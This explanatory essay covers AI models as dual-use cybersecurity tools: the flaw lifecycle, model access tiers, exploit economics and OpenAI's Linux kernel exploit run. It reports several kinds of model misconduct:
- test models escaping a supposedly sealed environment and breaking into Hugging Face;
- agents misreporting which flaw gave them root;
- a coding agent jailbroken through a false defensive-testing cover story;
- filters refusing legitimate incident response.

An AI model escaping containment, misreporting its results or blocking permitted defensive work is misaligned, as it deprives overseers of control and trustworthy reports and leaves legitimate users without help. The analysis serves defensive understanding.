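# AI for attackers and defenders: dual use, the attack surface of frontier models, and unknown unknowns

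## Dual use, software flaws and frontier models: the basics

A tool or skill is dual-use when it serves both protective and harmful ends. Export law applies the term to goods with civilian and military uses. The standard example in computer security is a program that lists a network's weak points, which helps both the network's owner and an intruder. AI models that find software flaws and prove that they are real are also dual-use. By late 2026, developers were selling the strongest of these models with some security tasks blocked, or only to customers they had vetted.

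Dual use is a property of a tool, regardless of who holds it, while misuse is something a person does with the tool. An administrator who scans a competitor's network misuses the scanner, but the program itself is unchanged. Uplift is the help a user gains from a tool beyond what other means would have given, so it also depends on the user. A professional intruder who owns better software gains almost nothing from a simple scanner, while a beginner may gain a good deal. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has many uses across many trades. A large language model is both dual-use and general-purpose, while a network scanner is only dual-use.

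### The life of a flaw

In an invented example, a small company sells appointment software that clinics run on their own servers. A programmer adds a page where patients can download letters from their doctor. The page checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the letter belongs to that visitor. Nobody notices, because the page works for patients who ask for their own letters, and the company ships it to four hundred clinics.

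The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in a system that lets someone do what the system should forbid. It exists from the day of the mistake, even if nobody knows about it. Two years later, a security researcher reads the code and suspects the flaw. Most suspicions from reading code turn out to be wrong, so she writes a short program that logs in as one test patient and fetches another test patient's letter. That program is an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of a vulnerability. It gives her the evidence the company will want before it spends a week on repairs, but a thief could run the same program overnight and download the whole archive.

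At this stage the flaw is a zero-day, because the people who could fix it do not know about it and have had zero days to work on it. The researcher reports it privately and agrees to keep quiet until a fix is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Her silence protects the clinics only until someone else finds the flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. If that person is a thief, the company will learn of it only from the damage, if at all.

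The company then writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and publishes it with a notice. The flaw is now called an N-day, where N is the number of days since disclosure. Some clinics install the patch within hours, some wait for a quiet weekend, and a few no longer have anyone who knows how to install it. Disclosure increases the risk to clinics that haven't updated, because the flaw is still open on their servers and is now much easier to find. Anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see which check the company added.

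Installing the patch is the slow part of fixing a software flaw. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation for US decision makers, lists patch deployment among the defensive tasks that are hard to speed up, because several teams have to coordinate and a careless change can break something else.

### The dispute over SATAN

People argued over tools of this kind long before AI models could read code. On April 5, 1995, the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, free on the internet. The user named a machine or a whole network in a web browser and chose a light, normal or heavy scan. *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995), written for the US Department of Energy's incident-response team, explained that the program then listed weak points and ways to remove them. SATAN looked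 only for known flaws, but The Independent noted that information about them had been hard to collect and that in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to find it.

The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported on the day of release that government, corporate and military operators had pleaded with the two men to give the program only to a limited group of law-abiding experts. Silicon Graphics had already fired Farmer over the plan to release it. The two men answered that only wide availability would make the internet's computers secure. Their documentation, *What SATAN Is*, called the program a "two-edged sword" and argued that intruders and would-be intruders already had far more capable tools, which would now be called an argument about uplift. The CERT Coordination Center, which published security warnings from Carnegie Mellon University, granted in its 1995 advisory that the flaws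 were old, but it expected an easy, widely available way to find them to raise the threat to sites that had not fixed them. The two sides disagreed about how much SATAN would add to what intruders could already do. Fisher thought the outcome for any one system would depend on who ran SATAN on it first.

*SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (Ley, 1995), a message posted to the Bugtraq mailing list five days after the release, made fun of the hordes of attackers who had failed to appear. It also noted that the program needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot for the time. Five days is too short a period to support firm conclusions. The same argument continued over full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw in complete detail. Supporters said publication let administrators protect themselves and shamed vendors into writing patches, while opponents said it gave intruders instructions.

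The 1995 argument applies only in part to AI models. SATAN looked for N-days, so an administrator who ran it first could usually act on the results the same afternoon. Current models also find zero-days, and a defender who finds one first does not yet have a patch for it. Zero-days can be a large share of the flaws found. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained for security work, to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. These are OpenAI's own figures, as reported in Fortune in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). The exploits let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it, but they do not give an outsider access.

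### Models, agents and harnesses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most frontier models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters (the numbers that training produces) on its own servers and can refuse requests or close accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision.

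An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps toward a goal. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. The harness is the software around the model that gives it those tools, splits up its work and checks its results.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a preprint on access to frontier AI, describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Operators whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state built a framework around a commercial coding agent and told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. This cover story was plausible because authorized testers and spies ask for many of the same steps. The model then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organizations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The operators still had to check its findings by hand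 because it exaggerated some and invented others.

### Attack, defense and target

The National Academies distinguish three roles for AI in cybersecurity. It can be a tool for attack, as in the espionage campaign, or for defense, as when a company uses a model to search its own code for flaws before a release. It can also be the target, as when an adversary corrupts the data a model learns from or feeds it misleading input. An AI system's attack surface is the set of points where an adversary can reach or influence it. Some of these may be unknown unknowns, meaning that nobody has thought of them.

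The National Academies stress that one system can play several roles at once. An agent that guards a network needs wide access to that network, so whoever takes control of the agent gets the same access. Security tools had this problem before AI. According to CERT's *SATAN Vulnerability* (1995), version 1.0 of SATAN opened a potential hole in the systems that ran it, and users had to upgrade to close the hole.

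The word "tool" suggests a user who wants the result, which is not always the case. In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed to be sealed. Woodward and Rogoyski see this as a failure of containment and reject the claim, made in much of the press, that the models had gone rogue. They argue that the models had been instructed to find complex paths through a computer system and that the operators had not reliably enforced any boundary. SATAN posed a much milder form of the problem. Its exploratory mode could probe machines that its user had never named, and the CERT Coordination Center advised users to limit each scan to specific hosts.

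### Which models exist and who can use them

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both offer the general public strong models that block some cybersecurity work, and offer vetted customers less restricted versions. Anthropic's two versions differ only in their safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that they are the same underlying model. When Fable's filters block a cybersecurity request, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In Anthropic's own test, Mythos rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. This is weaker evidence that it can find new flaws, because descriptions of the published ones may have been in its training data.

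OpenAI rates its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity on its internal risk scale. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that on N-days disclosed between June and August in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts, against 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited zero-days in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. No model defeated a fully protected target, and the fifteen hardest challenges went unsolved. OpenAI still tightened the default limits. It concedes that they obstruct some legitimate research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra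 even for permitted security tasks.

OpenAI's Daybreak program for vetted professionals has two tiers, which the company described in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. The Blue tier covers finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code and checking patches. The Red tier covers validating exploits, security testing and the specially trained cyber models. In the clinic example, the researcher's suspicion would fall under Blue and her test program under Red. Farmer and Venema drew a similar line earlier when they released a program that located weak points but left out their more intrusive tools.

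Open-weight models have no such gatekeeper. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize a British and American government assessment of one of the strongest, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In tests on 41 recent flaws in the V8 engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the most capable closed models averaged about twenty successes. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole intrusion once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show a gap in capability, not in what an ordinary customer could obtain.

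| Model | Who can use it | Limits on cyber work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | All users | Filters block exploit writing and penetration testing, the practice of trying to break into a system to assess its defenses | Help Net Security |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Organizations that pass verification; other enterprise customers through a code-scanning product | Looser than Fable's | Help Net Security |
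| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers | Stricter defaults for higher-risk requests | Infobae |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | A small group of approved Daybreak Red customers, with all Red customers to follow | Training reduces refusals on certain dual-use tasks | Shao |
| Gemini 4 Argon, version for defenders (Google) | Vetted defenders in the Fairwind Program | No cyber guardrails | Shao |
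| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Anyone with the hardware to run it | Safeguards did not prevent offensive attempts in the government tests | Woodward and Rogoyski |

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has since tried both Astra models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way through. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July, never succeeded. Because of a setup error, the Astra models started with more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though without login credentials. The result is therefore good evidence of what they can do once inside a network, but not of whether they could get in.

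Governments can also decide who has access to frontier models. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, and that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

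## Why one capability serves both attackers and defenders

The argument that a model cannot be good at defense alone rests on three premises:

1. Finding a flaw is the same task whoever does it.
2. Proving that a flaw is real often means building at least part of an exploit.
3. The text of a request does not show its purpose.

If all three premises hold, a model that helps people protect software also helps people attack it, and its developer cannot tell the two uses apart by reading what users type. Each premise holds for only some security work, so the conclusion is stronger for some skills than for others.

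### Finding a flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for flaws with Mythos Preview, a model it released in April 2026 to selected companies and open-source developers. Anthropic put a program and its source code in an isolated container. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw, so that files handling logins or data from the internet were checked early. Many copies of the model then worked on different files in parallel. Each copy read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check. The prompt was essentially a request to find a security vulnerability. This procedure does not depend on who owns the software or how the results are used.

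Defenders do start with more information, however. A company has the source code of its closed products, the design documents and the people who wrote them, while an outsider may have only the compiled program or a server's replies. Anthropic's limits on Opus 5, released to the public in July 2026, roughly match this difference in access. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, users may search source code for flaws, but filters block searches of compiled programs.

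That rule gives defenders little advantage with open-source software, because attackers can download the same code. The advantage is also shrinking for closed software. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs and then search it for flaws. They report finding some in closed browsers and operating systems, though outsiders could not check this at the time because the vendors had not yet released patches. OpenAI (2026) concluded from the break-in at Hugging Face that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. Defenders can therefore search their own systems more easily and thoroughly, but they do so with the same skill that attackers need.

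### Proving that a flaw is real

Memory-safety flaws are a large class of flaws that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. A crash is enough to prove that one exists, and a tool that monitors the running program can catch the first bad access. Anthropic used this check when it searched the Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and sent 112 reports to Firefox's maker, Mozilla. Carlini and colleagues write that every report described a real bug. Turning an input that crashes a browser into a method of taking over someone's computer requires much more work, so a defender can sometimes prove a flaw without doing much of what an attacker would need to do.

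But a crash does not show how serious the flaw is. The Firefox search led to 22 recognized vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity, and Anthropic concedes that some of the reports had no bearing on security. Mythos Preview later found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, which Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to turn into a working exploit. With a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, someone reading the code might have assumed that a standard protection would stop an attacker. But the model wrote a complete exploit, which showed that the protection did not cover that code and that anyone on the internet could take over an affected server.

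Some flaws cause no crash. In the clinic example, the proof of the flaw was another patient's letter. A defender who only wants to repair memory errors can often stop after finding a crash, but one who has to decide what to repair first, or who suspects a mistake in the program's logic, needs something closer to an exploit.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows why this matters in daily work. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites and applications, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, usually with words like "possibly" attached, and an engineer has to spend time dismissing each false one. Cloudflare built a harness to reduce that work:

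- One agent maps the code, notes where outside data enters and writes a list of narrow search tasks.
- About fifty agents search at once, each for one kind of flaw in one area, and they can compile and run test code to check a suspicion.
- A separate agent, which cannot add findings of its own, tries to disprove each result.
- Further steps send poorly covered areas back for another search and merge duplicates.
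- For flaws in shared code, tracing agents check whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw in each program that uses that code.
- Reachable flaws lead to new searches, and a final agent writes a report in a fixed format.

Cloudflare considers the tracing step the most important because it shows whether an outsider can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview helped most with the proofs. When its test code failed, it read the error, changed its guess and tried again. Other frontier models in the same harness found many of the same bugs but tended to stop after describing them. Mythos Preview could also combine several minor bugs, which might otherwise have sat in a backlog, into one serious attack. Cloudflare published no error rates, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The improvement comes from working exploits, which show whether a finding deserves an engineer's time but are also what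 attackers want.

### Discovery and exploit development

Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are different skills, and models became good at them at different times. In early 2026, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the Firefox bugs it had reported and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two such exploits. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them and that this gave defenders the advantage, but it did not expect the gap to last very long.

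About a month later, it published the results of the same test for Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports 250 attempts in total, five for each of 50 categories of crash. The success rate had risen from 0.8 to 72.4 percent. Many of the 181 successful attempts may have used the same bugs. The test also left out some of Firefox's protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage a malicious page can do. An attacker would have needed further flaws to take over a real user's computer. Both models faced the same weakened target, so these limits affect the comparison much less.

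The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview also finished well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on an exploitation test from researchers outside Anthropic, at Carnegie Mellon University. The test scores progress in five tiers, up to running any command on the target.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they relied on tests of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview,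 and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks.

The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found no discovery benchmark that still left room for improvement, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organizations. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free model use, and more searching with older models might have produced part of the same rise. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, though, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

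The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview, of which one was a low-severity vulnerability and four were false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that earlier models had already found what Mythos Preview could find in curl, though curl may have had few flaws left. The review concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploitation and produced fewer false positives, but that its advance in discovery on a fixed budget was uncertain. The curl results don't show a reduction in false positives, but Cloudflare also reported one. A model that can test suspected flaws by exploiting them would plausibly make fewer false reports.

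### When a patch shows where the flaw was

Attackers can also start from a patch, as in the clinic example. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, reported in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. In the examples the researchers describe in detail, it started with only a public identifier and a reference to the fix. In a few cases it cited published walkthroughs, so it did not work out every exploit from scratch. The researchers' published examples also depend on a setting that is turned off on most hardened machines.

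Once a patch is out, attackers and defenders need different things. An administrator already knows the flaw is real, because the developer has said so, and mainly needs to install the update. An exploit might help her decide how urgent the update is or test whether it worked, but an attacker can do nothing without one. Skill at writing exploits is therefore more useful to attackers at this stage. Before the patch, the same skill can be very useful to a developer with a thousand unconfirmed findings.

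### What a request reveals about its purpose

The version of Mythos Preview that Cloudflare used lacked the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models, but it still refused some requests. It refused to look for flaws in one project, then complied after an unrelated change to the project's environment, even though the code was the same. In another case, it confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit until someone reworded the request. Cloudflare's purpose was legitimate throughout, so the refusals depended on something other than the user's purpose.

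Hugging Face's security team had a worse version of this problem in July 2026. After the break-in, it had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents and wanted to know what they had done and which credentials they had touched. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that the team first sent the material to frontier models hosted by commercial providers. Because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, the providers' filters, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker," blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. The team estimated that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026)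 identifies the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

People drew different policy lessons from this. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, as saying that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and that limits on American models only made the country less competitive. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is built around open models, argued that defenders need such models because they can't risk refusals during an attack. The company's own disclosure was more cautious. In it, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident, but said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

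The case is good evidence that the filters were too crude, but weaker evidence that attack and defense are inseparable. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the filters treated analyzing an exploit as if it were launching one. Explaining an exploit could help an attacker reuse it, but an intrusion timeline and a list of exposed credentials are mostly useful to the victim, so a better filter might have allowed that work.

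Filters can also miss real attacks. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* covers more than 1,000 sessions in which attackers used older commercial models. Across all the sessions, OpenAI's Codex flagged one policy violation and Claude flagged nine. Claude also flagged the researchers several times while they were building a tool to analyze the logs.

A provider can also check who is asking. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, blames Hugging Face for not getting an exemption through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, argued in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. They may both be partly right, since a program that requires an application in advance does little for a company that first needs it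 during an attack. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own program for trusted users only after the incident. Identity checks give the provider information that the text of a request lacks, but the provider still cannot know what a verified user will do with an exploit.

### Skills that lean toward defense

Some security skills are more useful to defenders than to attackers, and writing patches is the most obvious example. When a model writes a patch, Anthropic recommends checking that the original flaw can no longer be exploited and that the program still does everything else it should. The first check needs an input that triggers the flaw, so the patching agent still handles part of an attack. The second has little use outside defense and is easy to get wrong. When Cloudflare let a model write patches, a few fixed the bug but quietly broke other code.

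Detection rules, which pick out signs of an intrusion in a system's logs, also favor defenders. An attacker might study them to avoid being caught, but they mainly help whoever has the logs. Formal proof favors defenders even more, because it shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. A successful proof gives an attacker almost nothing, though a failed attempt may point to a flaw. A proof covers only the requirements in the specification. If the clinic software's specification had required a login but omitted whose letters a patient could see, the faulty page would have passed.

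Public measurements provide little information about these skills. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defense, and it tests whether models can read threat reports and write detection rules. A model could get much better at defensive work without its score on the index rising much.

It is unclear how far developers can train defensive skills separately from offensive ones. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, and that in the company's own test Opus 5 found flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5 but was much worse at exploiting them. Thezvi notes that on the Firefox test, Opus 5 had almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5, but its full success rate exceeded that of the older Opus 4.8 by only about half as much as Mythos 5's did. Anthropic said in September that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all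 of its cyber tests.

This suggests that training choices can limit exploit development somewhat. But Opus 5 is also cheaper than the Mythos models, and part of the difference may come from lower general ability. Mythos Preview could write exploits even though, according to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic never explicitly trained it to. They say the same general improvements in coding and reasoning made it better at both patching and exploiting. Even if training could fully separate finding flaws from exploiting them, a model that only finds flaws would still help attackers with part of their work.

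### The case for teaching agents to hack

The preprint *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) accepts that offensive and defensive skills overlap, and argues that defenders should deliberately develop the offensive ones, extending penetration testing to AI. Its central claim is that filters, refusals and access rules cannot stop attackers who run open-weight models or train their own. If such attacks will happen anyway, defenders need agents that can show them which flaws attackers are likely to exploit.

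Under the plan, researchers would first build tests that cover every stage of an attack. They would then train offensive agents in simulated networks, where each exploit either works or fails, which gives a clear training signal. Finally, developers would keep the offensive agents in isolated, audited environments and use records of their attacks to train defensive-only agents for release. The released agents would detect intrusions, trace flaws to their causes and repair them.

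Zhuo and colleagues raise several objections to their own argument: good data on real attacks is scarce, attackers may not trust unreliable agents, and AI progress may stall. They reply that even partial automation would change what attackers can afford, and that planning around a stall would be reckless. Events have mostly supported them. In the captured logs, attackers use commercial agents despite their faults, and Mythos Preview appeared two months after the preprint.

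The plan for containment has looked weaker since July. According to OpenAI, the models that broke into Hugging Face first escaped their test environment by exploiting a zero-day in third-party software. An agent trained to find such flaws is especially hard to contain because the environment that confines it is also software. Zhuo and colleagues ask for strict isolation and minimal access, but a plan that depends on containment also needs a way to check whether the containment is good enough before the agent finds a flaw in it.

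The defensive-only agents also fit poorly with the rest of the argument. Zhuo and colleagues say that removing attack code from training data fails because offensive ability comes from general reasoning about software. An agent that can trace a flaw to its cause has much of that ability, and learning from successful attacks is unlikely to reduce it. They also warn that attackers can cheaply retrain a model to remove its restrictions, and attackers could do this to any defensive agent released for download. Releasing the patches and tests that the offensive work produces would be safer than releasing the agents.

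The case for more offensive training has also weakened as general models have improved. In February, the best score the preprint listed on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, was 28.9 percent. By June, Epoch AI suspected that models had essentially reached the maximum score. Defenders need exploit-writing skill to sort their findings, but they can now get much of it from models that nobody deliberately trained to hack.

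## What AI changes in the cost of an attack

An attack pays when the expected gain is larger than the expected cost. If p is the chance of success and V is what success is worth to the attacker, the condition is:

p × V > F + B + R + K

F is the cost of finding a flaw, B the cost of building an exploit for it, and R the cost of running the operation. K is the expected cost of capture, which is the chance of getting caught times the penalty. The condition also fits spies, although they value intelligence more than money and have less to fear from capture while their government protects them.

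An attacker pays F and B once for each exploit, however many targets run the same software, but pays R and K for every target. Attacking n similar targets is profitable when n × (pV − R − K) is larger than F + B.

The evidence that AI lowers costs is strongest for finding flaws (F) and building exploits (B). Both used to depend on a small number of skilled people. Turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average, according to a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025).

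R is also mostly skilled labor. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, estimates that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work. An article in Just Security gives Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine as an example of the shortage of skilled labor: within weeks of the 2022 invasion, the operators had used up their prepared tools and switched to cruder methods. Agents could take over much of this labor, but the evidence for R is less direct than for F and B.

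AI hardly changes V. Stolen patient letters are worth the same however the thief got them, and he still has to sell them or collect a ransom. AI could raise or lower K. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another US think tank, warns that AI-written messages and code lack the personal habits that analysts use to identify attackers. But an attacker who uses a hosted model gives its developer a record of the operation, and Anthropic itself detected the 2025 espionage campaign run on its coding agent.

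### An illustration: when a small clinic becomes worth attacking

All the figures in this example are invented. A criminal gang considers attacking a clinic whose booking software was written for it alone. The gang would demand $20,000 and expects one attack in five to end in payment, so pV is $4,000. Running the attack would cost $1,000, and the risk of capture adds another $500. A specialist would charge $15,000 to find a flaw and build an exploit. The total cost of $16,500 exceeds pV, so the gang does not attack.

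If AI cuts the cost of the specialist's part to $1,300, the total drops to $2,800 and the attack becomes profitable. A hospital with a pV of $100,000 is worth attacking at either cost, so the cheaper exploit only adds to the gang's profit.

But when clinics share a program, the gang gains $2,500 from each one after the costs of running the attack and risking capture, so even at the old price it would have profited from the seventh clinic onward. A program used by four hundred clinics was therefore already worth attacking. Cheaper exploits make the most difference to organizations whose software few others use. They make no difference to a clinic with a pV below $1,500, because the running cost and the risk of capture alone exceed the gain. That clinic would be in danger only if those costs fell or the attack became more likely to succeed.

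Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls the older shortage of expert attackers "attacker scarcity." Under it, a software company with fifty employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion, however weak its defenses, because the few people capable of one have more valuable targets. *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls such organizations "secure-by-apathy." Irregular's business is testing AI models, so it has an interest in the subject, but its point follows from the cost condition. Irregular also argues that a model can change the economics of attacks without carrying out an entire attack, as long as it speeds up the steps that used to require an expert.

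### The Linux kernel run

The most detailed public figures for F and B come from OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, reports that the search found 948 flaws at a cost of $1.2 million for the API, the paid service through which programs use a model. Each flaw lets someone with an ordinary account gain access to root, the account with full control of a Linux machine.

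Press accounts of the post break the run down by stage:

1. Scout agents picked out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* puts this at 5,034 targets and 2.8 million lines of code, about 7 percent of the kernel.
2. Analyst agents read that code and produced 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*.
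3. Triage agents tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 of them, or 74.7 percent, in 30 hours.
4. Exploit agents worked on the most promising flaws, on machines with the normal protections of a desktop Linux system. They wrote 1,169 working root exploits, plus 291 demonstrations of flaws that leak information. Many of the root exploits used the same flaws, and after grouping them OpenAI counted 948 distinct ones.
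5. Other agents wrote a patch for each flaw, and human researchers reviewed every exploit, patch and severity rating before reporting anything to the kernel's maintainers.

The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. In a sample of the exploits, the agents used ten techniques that were new to OpenAI's researchers and the outside experts they consulted.

OpenAI had done a similar run with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. It also tried the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a hardened kernel that Google maintains for a bug-hunting program and that exposes less code to attack.

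| Run | Root exploits | API credits | Credits per exploit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | about $3,095 | ENTER.CO |
| October 2026, newer cyber model | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,279 | Help Net Security |
| Hardened kernel | 21 | $32,936 | about $1,568 | Help Net Security |

Between July and October the cost per exploit fell by almost 60 percent, even though the kernel had received three more months of security fixes (Infobae, *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas*, 2026). OpenAI also spent more than twice as much in October as in July. Extra spending usually brings diminishing returns, so the system probably improved more than the fall in average cost suggests.

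The hardened kernel raised the cost per exploit by only about a fifth. The test stopped at 21 exploits, though, and the next 21 might have cost much more, so the result may be less discouraging for defenders than it looks. Google's program had accepted 26 exploits of this kind in all of 2026.

OpenAI compared its costs with prize money. Two hacking contests, Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a root exploit in Linux. At those prices, the October results would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. This overstates what anyone could earn, because the contests pay that much for exploits that are rare, and nobody would pay the same for the nine-hundredth. The estimate of about $1.5 million for the 21 hardened-kernel exploits is more realistic, since Google's program had already accepted more than 21 exploits that year, but Google has not accepted these.

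All of these figures come from OpenAI, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the report reads partly like marketing for an unreleased model. Infobae writes that OpenAI regards its costs as a ceiling because better tools should make the process cheaper. That may be true of the API credits, but the credits don't include the salaries of the people who built the system and spent days checking its results. An outside attacker also could not have bought the same run, because OpenAI had not released the model.

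Some of the flaws would have been worth less to an attacker. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, maintainers had already patched 61 and were preparing patches for another 43, and 299 more were under public discussion. Excluding these 403 flaws raises the price to about $2,226 for each of the remaining 545.

The agents' own reports were also unreliable. In an early run they claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had reached root through a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check. An attacker would still have had root access after such an error, but a defender might patch the wrong code and believe the problem was solved.

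The most important limit is that an attacker first needs an account on the machine, so the $1,279 covers one part of an attack.

The cost of finding other kinds of flaws is falling too, though the evidence is thinner. The security firm Xint tried seven generally available models on a critical zero-day in Chrome's V8 engine. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the flaw was out of reach in May 2026, cost $43 to find in July and cost $4 in September, about a tenfold drop in two months. This evidence covers a single flaw and comes from a company that sells automated security testing. Xint also knew the flaw was there, whereas an attacker has to pay for searches that find nothing as well.

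### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Most of R goes on the work after the initial break-in: exploring the network, collecting passwords and moving from one machine to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

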